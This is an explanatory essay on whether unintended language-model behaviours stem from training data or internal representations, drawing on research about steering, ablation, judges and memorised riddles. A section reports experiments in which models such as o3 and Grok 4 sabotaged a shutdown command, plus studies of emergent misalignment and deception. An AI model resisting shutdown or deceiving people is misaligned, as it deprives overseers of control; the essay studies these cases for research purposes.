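# Where unintended model behaviours come from: training data versus internal representations

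## Two kinds of explanation and when they compete

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its developers choose the text it learns from and how it learns, but they don't write its behaviour by hand, and some of that behaviour surprises them. In April 2025, changes to ChatGPT made it flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew the changes. A year later, OpenAI's GPT models began mentioning goblins. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces both episodes to the later stages of training.

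To explain an unintended behaviour, some researchers tend to look at what went into the model, meaning the training text, the example answers and the rewards. Others look at the network itself and how it encodes concepts in numbers while it processes a text. A behaviour can have a cause in the data and a cause in the network at the same time, so the two kinds of explanation are mostly compatible, although people often present them as rivals. Some real disagreements remain, and they matter in practice because they concern what the model will do next and how to stop the unintended behaviour.

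### Training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program computes a loss from the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower probability means a higher loss. CSET gives the example of the text "to be or not to". If the network confidently predicts "the", the loss is high, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights (the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections) to make "the" less likely there and "be" more likely. The weights start out random, so any structure in the finished network comes from an enormous number of these small adjustments.

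Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A purely pretrained model continues text well, but it is a poor assistant and has little tendency to refuse harmful requests. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers, or by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to favour the kind rated highly. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller, chosen dataset. The base model may be purely pretrained or a finished assistant, and the difference matters when tracing where a behaviour came from.

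### Activations, features and how to change them

As a text passes through the network, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A representation is the way a concept shows up in these activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on network internals, defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", which may or may not have a human name. Many neurons are active for several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations, which are particular mixtures of many neurons, rather than single neurons. A feature is a direction that tends to be active when a particular concept or pattern is present.

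If *h* is the activations at some layer and *φ* is a direction of length one that represents a feature, then *φ*ᵀ*h* measures how strongly the feature is present. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *αφ*, where *α* sets the strength of the change and is negative when the researcher wants less of the feature. Ablation removes the feature, for instance by replacing *h* with *h* − (*φ*ᵀ*h*)*φ*, to test whether the behaviour persists. One common way to find a direction is to run the model on contrasting pairs of texts, such as one in which an adviser holds to a sound assessment and one in which the adviser gives way to please the client, and take the average difference between the two sets of activations.

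All this relies on the approximation that a model represents each concept as a single direction. Some concepts don't fit this, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which successfully steers a model towards refusing requests may be only part of how that model encodes refusal.

### The two explanations, stated exactly

Giving a data explanation of a behaviour means claiming that the behaviour would have been absent or rarer if the training data or rewards had been different. Giving a representation explanation means claiming that the behaviour depends on a particular internal encoding, so that changing the encoding changes the behaviour.

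Both explanations are causal claims of the same form. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) sets out the interventionist standard, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. The two explanations concern different points in one causal chain. Data and rewards shape the weights, the weights and the prompt determine the activations, and the activations produce the output. If the weights are held fixed, editing the training data doesn't change the output, so by this definition the internal representation is a more direct cause than the data. But the data are still an indirect cause, so it is consistent to say that a model flatters people both because raters rewarded flattery and because a certain direction is active.

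The two kinds of explanation still look like rivals, perhaps partly for psychological reasons. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, cite research showing that people reduce explanations to the causes nearest the outcome, a habit that would favour whatever lies inside the network. Another reason is that researchers often study the two separately. Barez and colleagues observe that many methods for tracing a behaviour to training examples attribute it entirely to the data and ignore the internal computation. One such method is the influence function, a formula that estimates how a result would change if one training example had more or less weight. Researchers have begun to combine the two kinds of explanation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces individual internal units back to the training examples that produced them, and tests the method by removing or adding such examples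 during pretraining. This kind of account uses the data to explain a representation, which in turn explains the behaviour.

People can mistake a correlation for either kind of explanation. A phrase may be common in both the training text and the output, but this is only a correlation until someone compares models trained with and without the phrase. Likewise, a researcher may be able to decode a concept from a network's activations even though nothing in the output depends on it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but it would not follow that the pond represents the word, let alone uses it.

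### How a trait works and how it came about

Biologists have faced a similar confusion. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, recounts how Ernst Mayr separated questions about how a biological mechanism works from questions about why organisms came to be the way they are, and how the ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded this distinction into four questions in 1963. These are what the mechanism is, how it develops in the individual, what its evolutionary history is, and what advantage it gives. For example, a physiologist can explain fever by describing the mechanisms that detect an infection and raise the body's temperature, while an evolutionary biologist can explain it by the selective advantage of a raised temperature. The two explanations are compatible. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on human evolution, restates Tinbergen's point that many apparent disagreements disappear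 once the parties see that they are answering different questions about the same trait.

The questions apply loosely to neural networks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts them and notes that interpretability research already concentrates on mechanism. The fit is loose because training is hard to place. Nesse's scheme counts both mechanism and individual development as proximate explanations, as opposed to evolutionary ones. Training resembles individual development because it is the history of one network, but it also resembles natural selection because it keeps whatever lowers the loss. The simpler distinction between how a trait works and how it came about still applies, and it is enough for most purposes here.

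### Naomi Saphra's argument about finished models

Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist now at Boston University, thinks it is a mistake to study mechanism now and leave history for later, even if the two questions are different. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023, Saphra argued that researchers who look only at a model's final state end up with "just-so stories", plausible accounts of what an internal structure is for that nobody has tested against how it developed. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, useful early in training and idle afterwards, or it may be just a side effect.

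The standard example comes from image classifiers, in which some neurons are active almost only for one class of picture, such as cats. Classifiers performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons' selectivity suggests that the classifier needs them, as Saphra explained in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, describe these neurons in *Position* as a vestige of early training. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, whereas most now ask why a finished model gave a particular output.

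Saphra argues that ablation may not settle the matter, because a neuron may be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage for reasons unrelated to its supposed function. Studying only finished models can also make an important component look irrelevant. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes work on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads, the components that determine which other words the network draws on, line up with grammatical relations such as that between a verb and its subject. Across 25 finished models, there was no significant correlation between how well the heads did this and how well the model handled grammar. During training, however, the grammatical attention pattern appeared abruptly at about 20,000 steps, and the grammar scores jumped soon after. Suppressing the pattern during training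 left the model persistently poor at grammar, and encouraging it made the jump happen earlier.

This is strong evidence that studying training can reveal a dependence that is hidden in the finished model. Representation explanations still have value. If removing an encoding reliably removes a behaviour, then the behaviour depends on that encoding, whatever its history. But this doesn't establish why the encoding is there, or whether the model would depend on it in other circumstances. Saphra also acknowledges that watching training does not replace intervention, and that some simple claims about a finished model require no evidence about its history.

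### Surface statistics or an abstract concept

An example in the Gradient essay introduces the main dispute. Suppose a network gives similar representations to words that belong together grammatically, such as "football" and "match". The network may have learned grammar, or it may have learned only that "football match" is a frequent pair. The second explanation relies only on surface statistics, which are countable properties of the training text, such as how often a word or word sequence occurs.

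A behaviour can have both a data explanation and a representation explanation, so setting one against the other is a confusion. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) calls one version of this confusion the "String Statistics Strawman", the argument that models learn from strings of words, statistics of strings do not suffice for grammar, and therefore models have no grammar. The inference fails because a network that learns from strings may still encode something more abstract than strings. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) offers a possible example, in which a model acted on a relation between the meanings of verbs when the instructions called for it, although it had presumably learned those meanings from patterns that include which words occur together. A model's reliance on such patterns can also change within one training run. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding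 in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a token for something in a scene helped a model predict the matching spoken word. At first the benefit followed how often the two tokens had occurred together, but later gains departed from those counts.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple linear formula could recover the coordinates of places from the activations of the language model Llama-2, and took this as evidence that the model learns more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. The list is the same in every context. These vectors accounted for between 50 and 59 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Llama-2 accounted for around 90 per cent, but most of its advantage came from putting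 places in the right country, which richer word associations would also help with. Barenholtz concludes that recovering a property from activations is not enough to distinguish a representation of that property from word associations, but does not test causal evidence.

Both sides accept that the training text is the cause and must accept that something in the network encodes what was learned. They disagree about how much that encoding covers.

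### Two models that agree until they do not

In a hypothetical case, a mail-order firm fine-tunes two copies of the same assistant on the same past customer conversations, changing only the random order of the examples. Both copies then promise refunds for late parcels without first checking the order, which the firm did not intend. In the training conversations, customers with late parcels nearly always wrote "still hasn't arrived", and staff nearly always gave a refund. One copy, the phrase model, has memorised that this phrase leads to a refund. The other, the lateness model, bases refunds on an abstract feature for late delivery. The two copies give identical answers to messages like those in the training data.

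Both explanations are true of both models. Neither model would have picked up the habit if the firm had left out the refund conversations, and in each the habit depends on an encoding, of a phrase in one model and of a concept in the other. To tell the models apart, one needs messages that contain only the phrase or only the concept, or an intervention on one without the other.

| Test | Phrase model | Lateness model |
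|---|---|---|
| "My parcel still hasn't arrived." | Refund | Refund |
| "Ten days now and my doorstep is empty." | No refund | Refund |
| "My sister still hasn't arrived, so please deliver on Friday." | Refund | No refund |
| The familiar complaint, with the lateness feature ablated | Refund | No refund |
| A question about opening hours, with the lateness feature added | No refund | Refund |

The complaints used to find the lateness direction must avoid the phrase. If the researcher compares familiar complaints with other messages, the resulting direction will mix the phrase with the concept, and ablating it may well stop the refunds in both models. The researcher must also test whether refunds depend on the lateness feature, as they do only in the lateness model, because any competent assistant, including the phrase model, probably encodes lateness somewhere.

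### Which inputs will show the behaviour next

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) ran something close to this experiment in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, training small models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same answer as moving the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the rule based on word order yields "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the rule based on sentence structure yields the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Every model scored 100 per cent on the first, familiar kind of sentence, but which rule it learned depended heavily on the training data. When the data contained no sentences with a clause embedded in the middle, none of the 50 runs, each from a different random starting point, learned the structural rule. When such sentences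 dominated the extra examples, most runs learned it.

That is a good data explanation, but such explanations can be incomplete. With some mixtures of sentences, models trained on the same data learned either the structural rule or the word-order rule, depending on the random seed. In those cases, the data explain how often each rule appears across many runs, but not which rule a given model learned. Finding that out requires testing the model on new sentences or examining its internal representations.

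Looking inside a model can help predict its behaviour, but a structure that predicts a behaviour may not help produce it. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. The familiar strings fitted two rules equally well, one that counts opening and closing brackets and one that checks whether they nest properly. Certain attention patterns on familiar strings predicted which models would apply the nesting rule to new strings. When the researchers flattened the attention, models with one type of pattern got worse at nesting on the new strings, but models with another type got better, so the second type had been interfering with the rule it predicted. The effect of this ablation on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones (0.24). Real networks are thus messier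 than the refund models, and an ablation that does nothing on familiar text is weak evidence that the structure will not matter elsewhere.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to causal analysis. Across tasks that included recalling facts and following instructions, internal features with a demonstrated causal role predicted whether a model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly, and did so better than features chosen without regard to cause. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues compared many models, whereas Huang and colleagues predicted whether particular outputs would be correct. Still, a feature may predict a behaviour without causing it, and a feature that causes a behaviour on familiar text may not do so on unfamiliar text. The problem is most acute in emergent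 misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples leads to broad misbehaviour that looks quite unlike the training data.

### Which repair will work

The firm with the two refund models might fine-tune them further on conversations in which the reply to "still hasn't arrived" asks for the order number. This should stop the phrase model from promising refunds, but the lateness model may simply learn an exception for those words and keep promising refunds to customers who complain about lateness in other words. Ablating the lateness feature would stop that model's refund promises, but it might also make the model worse at handling late parcels generally, and it would do nothing for the phrase model. Rewording the old complaints and training again from the start could even backfire, because a new model with no fixed phrase to memorise would be more likely to learn the concept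 of lateness and would still promise refunds.

Developers often patch a model's behaviour without changing the underlying association. Biderman and colleagues recall that when DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but did not change the model's bias. Biderman and colleagues would rather change training, but they admit that knowing the source of a behaviour is not yet enough to know how to do so. For example, no known training method can make women a chosen share of the people pictured in a profession, and setting the training images to that share does not achieve it.

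Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that identifying an internal mechanism and confirming it by intervention does not guarantee control of the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate when one is removed. Directions found on one set of examples also often steer the model poorly on related tasks. A repair is therefore a separate prediction, which researchers need to test on inputs they did not use to find the cause.

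## Measuring the behaviour and ruling out the prompt and the test

Before looking for a cause, the mail-order firm needs to know how often its assistant promises refunds without checking them, which messages lead it to do so, and whether the base model did the same. Otherwise the firm might search the training data for the source of a habit that the base model already had, that comes from a line in the prompt, or that only seems to exist because of how someone counted the promises.

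### How often, and compared with what

Suppose the firm samples 30 replies and finds no unchecked refund. If the true rate of unchecked refunds is *p* and the samples are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 0.05. For 30 samples, the limit is about 9.5 per cent, so the assistant may still be making the mistake in nearly one reply in ten. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the limit as 3/*n*, which gives 10 per cent here.

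Measuring rare behaviours takes far more samples. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.15 per cent. The base model and the fine-tuned model both had rates below that limit, so it took a much larger sample to show that fine-tuning had made failures rarer. The paper proposes a method that needs fewer runs. It makes failures more common by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token scores, counts them, and estimates the normal rate from that count.

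Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test run without failures can contribute to such comparisons. Suppose a repair either halved a failure rate of 1 in 100 or left it unchanged. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is about 14 times as likely if the repair halved the rate. If the original rate was 1 in 1,000, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

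These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and that the test inputs resemble the ones that matter. A thousand answers to one question give a precise rate for that question only. Many experiments on emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. For some fine-tuned models in these experiments, most misaligned answers came from a single question, so an average over all questions would be misleading.

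A rate also needs a comparison. Goblins in one answer in a thousand would need no special explanation if earlier models had mentioned them as often. A fine-tuned model can be compared with its base model, but a copy fine-tuned on harmless data is often a more informative comparison, because any fine-tuning can disturb a model. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes a small Llama assistant fine-tuned on 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and the like. By the paper's measure, 5.88 per cent of the assistant's coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless answers that mentioned things like manure and stool samples gave 4.52 per cent. An earlier experiment with fine-tuning on deliberately bad code had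 reported 4.01 per cent. A proper comparison would use the same model and scoring throughout, but a rate of 4 or 5 per cent after training on harmful examples is not enough to show that the harm in them caused the misalignment.

### Changing the prompt

Rewording the prompt is the easiest check. If the behaviour disappears, the wording is part of the cause, as it is for the firm's phrase model. If the behaviour persists across many rewordings, a memorised phrase is a less likely explanation.

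*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tested whether shared wording explained why models gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on well-behaved data. The researchers paraphrased the test questions so that they shared fewer words with the training questions. On gender equality, paraphrasing substantially reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but left it well above the base models' level. On physical safety, it had little consistent effect. Shared wording is therefore at most part of the explanation. But a paraphrase keeps the topic and many of the usual word associations, so a behaviour that persists after paraphrasing may still depend on something shallower than an abstract concept.

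A model can also appear sensitive to wording because of how its answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same test questions in 12 formats. When they scored a multiple-choice science test by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the listed options, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the formats, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Gemma-2 gave much the same answers in every format, and when another language model read them and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

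The next check is to remove or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. Users often can't see it. Someone who attributed the variety in DALL-E 2's pictures to its training images would have been wrong, because OpenAI was adding words to users' prompts. If a behaviour disappears when the system prompt is removed, the prompt is a cause, although training may still explain why the model responds to it that way. If the behaviour persists under several system prompts and under none, the cause is more likely to be in the weights.

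### Changing the sampling settings

A program picks each token of a model's output using the model's probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how readily it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so repeating a prompt 30 times gives something close to a single sample, and the rule of three doesn't apply.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small models, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests got different verdicts under different settings, such as a refusal in one run and full compliance in another. For a small Llama model, the share of requests whose verdict changed with the seed alone rose from 5.1 per cent at temperature zero to 23.6 per cent at temperature one. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero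 to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent scoring.

A behaviour that appears only at high temperature usually has a low probability under the model. Training may have made it slightly more likely without making it the model's usual response, and a test at temperature zero would miss it. Chance in sampling is a less plausible explanation for a behaviour that is common at every temperature.

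### Checking the judge

Researchers often have too many answers to read, so they use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one judge model score them under 12 differently worded instructions. The judge counted between 13.3 and 37.5 per cent of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the instructions. Most of the variation came from rewording instructions that were meant to be equivalent. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but several in the middle changed order. Zhang had no human ratings to compare with the judge's scores, so the experiment does not establish which wording was right.

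Copyright requests were the category most sensitive to the judge's instructions and the least stable for Larsen's Llama model. Larsen also used LLM judges, so part of that instability may come from the judge.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem in measuring emergent misalignment. They rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 42 per cent if a score of exactly 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned and 27 per cent if it didn't. When they averaged over the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probability, the rate was 32.7 per cent either way.

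When a single judge scores the results, comparisons seem to be more reliable than absolute rates. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) rescored its results with several judges. The main comparisons, such as more deception when the instructions called for it, held with every judge, but judges that agreed poorly with human raters could give very different rates.

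Comparing the judge with human raters is therefore necessary, but the two can agree even when the test is faulty. DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios meant to elicit deception, reports 97.1 per cent agreement between its judge and humans. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of its 150 scenarios had at least one version that left out a fact the model needed. In one, a client asks the model to present a donation certificate to the tax authority. The judge is told that no donation took place, but the model is given no sign of this, so its compliance is not evidence of deception.

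### Comparing checkpoints and model families

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. If a checkpoint with only pretraining already shows the behaviour, later training did not create it, though it may have made it more common. If the behaviour first appears between two checkpoints, the data and rewards used between them are the first things to investigate, but they may only have brought out something the model learned earlier. A model with only pretraining also needs a different style of prompt, which can itself change the result.

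When models from several developers share a behaviour, the cause may be something they have in common, such as web text or similar post-training, or it may be the test. A behaviour found in only one model family probably comes from that developer's data or methods.

### Shutdown resistance

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were solving maths problems and had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a notice that the next use of the command would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and answered later questions in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

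Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the model had been told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, with no clear indication of which mattered more. They varied the instructions in a similar set-up and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

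| Version | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clarified instructions. By the rule of three, their true rate of resistance could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, and Gemini's as high as 0.3 per cent. The investigators accept that more runs might find cases of resistance.

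The 7 per cent figure makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because anything other than immediately running the command counted as non-compliance, including looking around the file system first. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The clarified prompt also told Gemini to keep running the command, because in some runs it had stopped altogether, apparently to accept shutdown. Gemini also showed signs of treating the situation as a puzzle. Of the runs where it had been told in advance to allow shutdown but didn't comply immediately, 89 per cent included reasoning about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge.

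Palisade's clarifications worked less well. According to Thorstad, an instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut its resistance to 2 per cent. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own set-up and found them less effective than the ones it had written, which suggests that the exact wording explains some of the disagreement.

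Palisade replied that it had never claimed a survival motive and agreed that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete the task. It also argued that some prompt will remove almost any behaviour, so finding one reveals little about why the behaviour occurred. By the same reasoning, a demonstration means less if researchers tried hundreds of prompts to get it. Palisade says it found the resistance on about its second attempt.

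Some readers of the Google DeepMind post disagreed that ambiguity explained the behaviour. They thought the models had correctly inferred that shutdown would stop them from finishing the task, and that the clearer instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. One of the investigators replied that pursuing a goal given in the prompt is much less worrying than pursuing one the model carries across situations.

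The experiments are good evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the resistance, and they make a strong survival drive unlikely in these models. They don't explain why a model told to allow shutdown would ever put the maths first. Rewards for completing tasks are a plausible reason, but testing this would require comparing models trained with different rewards.

### Models built to misbehave

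Researchers often fine-tune a model to have a particular fault, such as a secret loyalty, so they can study the fault or practise detecting it. They call the result a model organism. The fine-tuning may damage the model in other ways, and someone looking for the cause of the fault may then find the cause of the damage instead.

When one team compared a range of these models with the originals, nearly all had become less consistent in their preferences, and they also followed instructions less well. Many still did well on a standard knowledge test, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. In one group of models trained on documents about a fictional AI system, 15.2 per cent of outputs mentioned names from those documents. In a sample of 300 such outputs, 41 per cent were responses to unrelated prompts. A method for uncovering hidden behaviour could succeed on such a model only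 because the model keeps repeating its training data.

Researchers disagree about how severe the damage is. The team also reported that one model used its reasoning format properly only 56 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent, but a developer of that model replied that they had deliberately trained it without reasoning. Another researcher objected that a conspicuous fault is not a defect in a model built to display it. Whether the damage matters depends on the experiment. Researchers can check by running the same tests on a copy fine-tuned on harmless data.

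### How much evidence to ask for

Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers often measure how frequently a behaviour occurs and then write as though they had found its cause. Their checklist asks researchers to write down two to five other explanations in advance, such as role-play or confusion, and to test them. To show that a specific factor is responsible, researchers need an intervention and evidence that it changes the target behaviour more than related behaviours.

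Measurements inside the network need the same caution. Gupta and colleagues tested two published probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. On sarcasm, games of "wrong answers only" and an actor's recited lines, the probes wrongly flagged deception in 87 to 100 per cent of cases. They seem to respond to falsehood or role-play more than to an intention to deceive.

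Demanding more evidence can delay action on serious risks. Gupta and colleagues answer that a measured rate can justify monitoring and further investigation before anyone knows the cause, provided that researchers describe the uncertainty honestly. The researcher who developed the judge for the original emergent misalignment experiments had a more practical objection. After reading around 500 answers that the judge had marked as misaligned, this researcher was satisfied that it worked, and thought that extra judges and human scores would have delayed the paper for almost no benefit. Another researcher replied that a slightly different judge prompt had shifted misalignment rates by around ten points in later projects, and that researchers had lost days looking for bugs in their code as a result. The developer conceded that more checks would have helped later work, and that showing a 10 per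 cent reduction in misalignment requires a better judge than showing that misalignment exists. Tests of competing explanations usually depend on similar differences in misalignment rates.

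## Testing whether training-text statistics predict the behaviour

Once the firm has ruled out the prompt and the scoring as causes, the simplest explanation to test is that the assistant repeats what was common in its training text. It requires no theory of what happens inside the network, and anyone with the training text, or similar text, can check it by counting how often the behaviour appears there.

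### Counting words and word sequences

Suppose a training text consists of four short sentences:

- The parcel has arrived.
- The parcel has gone.
- The parcel is late.
- The refund has arrived.

Two of the 16 words are "arrived", so the frequency of that word is 2/16. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and an n-gram probability is the share of times a particular word follows a given sequence of *n* − 1 words. "Has" occurs three times and "arrived" follows it twice, so the two-word probability of "arrived" after "has" is 2/3. "Parcel has" occurs twice and "arrived" follows it once, so the three-word probability is 1/2.

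Longer sequences include more context, but most of them never occur, even in a huge text. "Refund is" does not occur in the four sentences, so they can't be used to estimate the probability of "late" after it. A common remedy is to take the probability of "late" after "is" alone and multiply it by a fixed penalty.

The test is whether a behaviour becomes more common as the relevant counts in the training text rise. If word sequences explain the refund promises, the assistant should promise refunds most often after the phrases that staff most often answered with a refund.

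### How much of a model's prediction the counts explain

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran a broad test of this kind on over 1,400 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (weights). The test used over 110,000 words from ordinary web sentences that were in none of the models' training data. They tried to predict the log probability that a model gave each word from a weighted sum of the word's log frequency, its log five-word probability, and its similarity in meaning to its context. They measured similarity with static word vectors, the kind that Barenholtz compared with Llama-2.

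Early in training, when word frequency had its strongest effect, the three quantities explained a peak of 86 to 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then fell sharply. It fell furthest in the largest models, around the time they began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests, which suggests that they had started to use more complex cues. After the first steps of training, the fit never dropped below 50 per cent in any model, but for a fully trained large model, 50 per cent is a better estimate than 98.

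Counts from text the model had not trained on fitted almost as well as counts from its own training text. A good fit is therefore evidence that a model has learned common patterns in English, but very weak evidence that a particular dataset caused a particular behaviour.

The result does not directly apply to how an assistant behaves. All these models had only been pretrained, and post-training is largely meant to change which answers are likely. The measure also averages over ordinary words, most of which don't affect whether an assistant flatters someone or promises a refund. Such behaviour may depend on a single choice between "yes" and "no", both very common words, and a formula could fail to predict that choice even if it predicted nearly every other word in the reply. A five-word sequence also leaves out the system prompt and most of the customer's message.

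### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

Tasks with one right answer give a cleaner test, because it should make no difference how common the answer is. In a shift cipher, the writer moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". The reader recovers the message by shifting the letters back, and the procedure is the same whatever the message says.

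In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave such ciphers to GPT-4 and other models of the time. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

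They had predicted this from Bayes' rule, by which

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the cipher text, and the second how likely such a sentence is in general. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for all but one candidate, so the second has no effect. For a model that understands the cipher imperfectly, the first factor is above zero for several candidates, and the model tends to produce the more common sentence. GPT-4's mistakes fit this account. When decoding "their names were chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". It could hardly decode messages with a shift of ten, and for one of them it produced Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

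Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. People often use a shift of 13 in online forums to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times as common on the web as a shift of 12, which is no harder. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3 per cent with any other.

The team then tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). It did far better than the earlier models, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It did about as well on most rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy and from the first letters with 100 per cent, though the second letters took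 far more reasoning tokens. When the researchers made the tasks harder, o1 was less accurate on the rare versions. For instance, when all the words to be sorted began with "i", it was less accurate at putting them in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

These results are dated, and a current model may well decode every one of these sentences. But perfect scores on both kinds of item would not show that frequency had stopped mattering. To detect a remaining effect, a researcher would need to use harder items or compare how long the model reasons about each kind, as with o1 and the acronyms.

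### Famous riddles with one detail changed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy comes to town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, and a model that still mentions the horse is answering the famous version. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) includes similar puzzles. One changes the traditional river-crossing puzzle by giving the farmer's boat three secure compartments, so the wolf, goat and cabbage can all cross in one trip.

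Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, put 30 riddles and their altered versions to nine models, ten times each. The models got 84.9 per cent of the originals right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered versions. The 100 human participants did better on the altered versions (80.5 per cent) than on the originals (50.5 per cent), so the altered questions were not simply harder or badly worded. In 90.8 per cent of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if the riddle still contained a trick.

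To check for memorisation, the researchers gave the models the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. One model reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly, the most of any tested. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memorisation contributed to the errors, since general skill at riddles should have helped with both versions.

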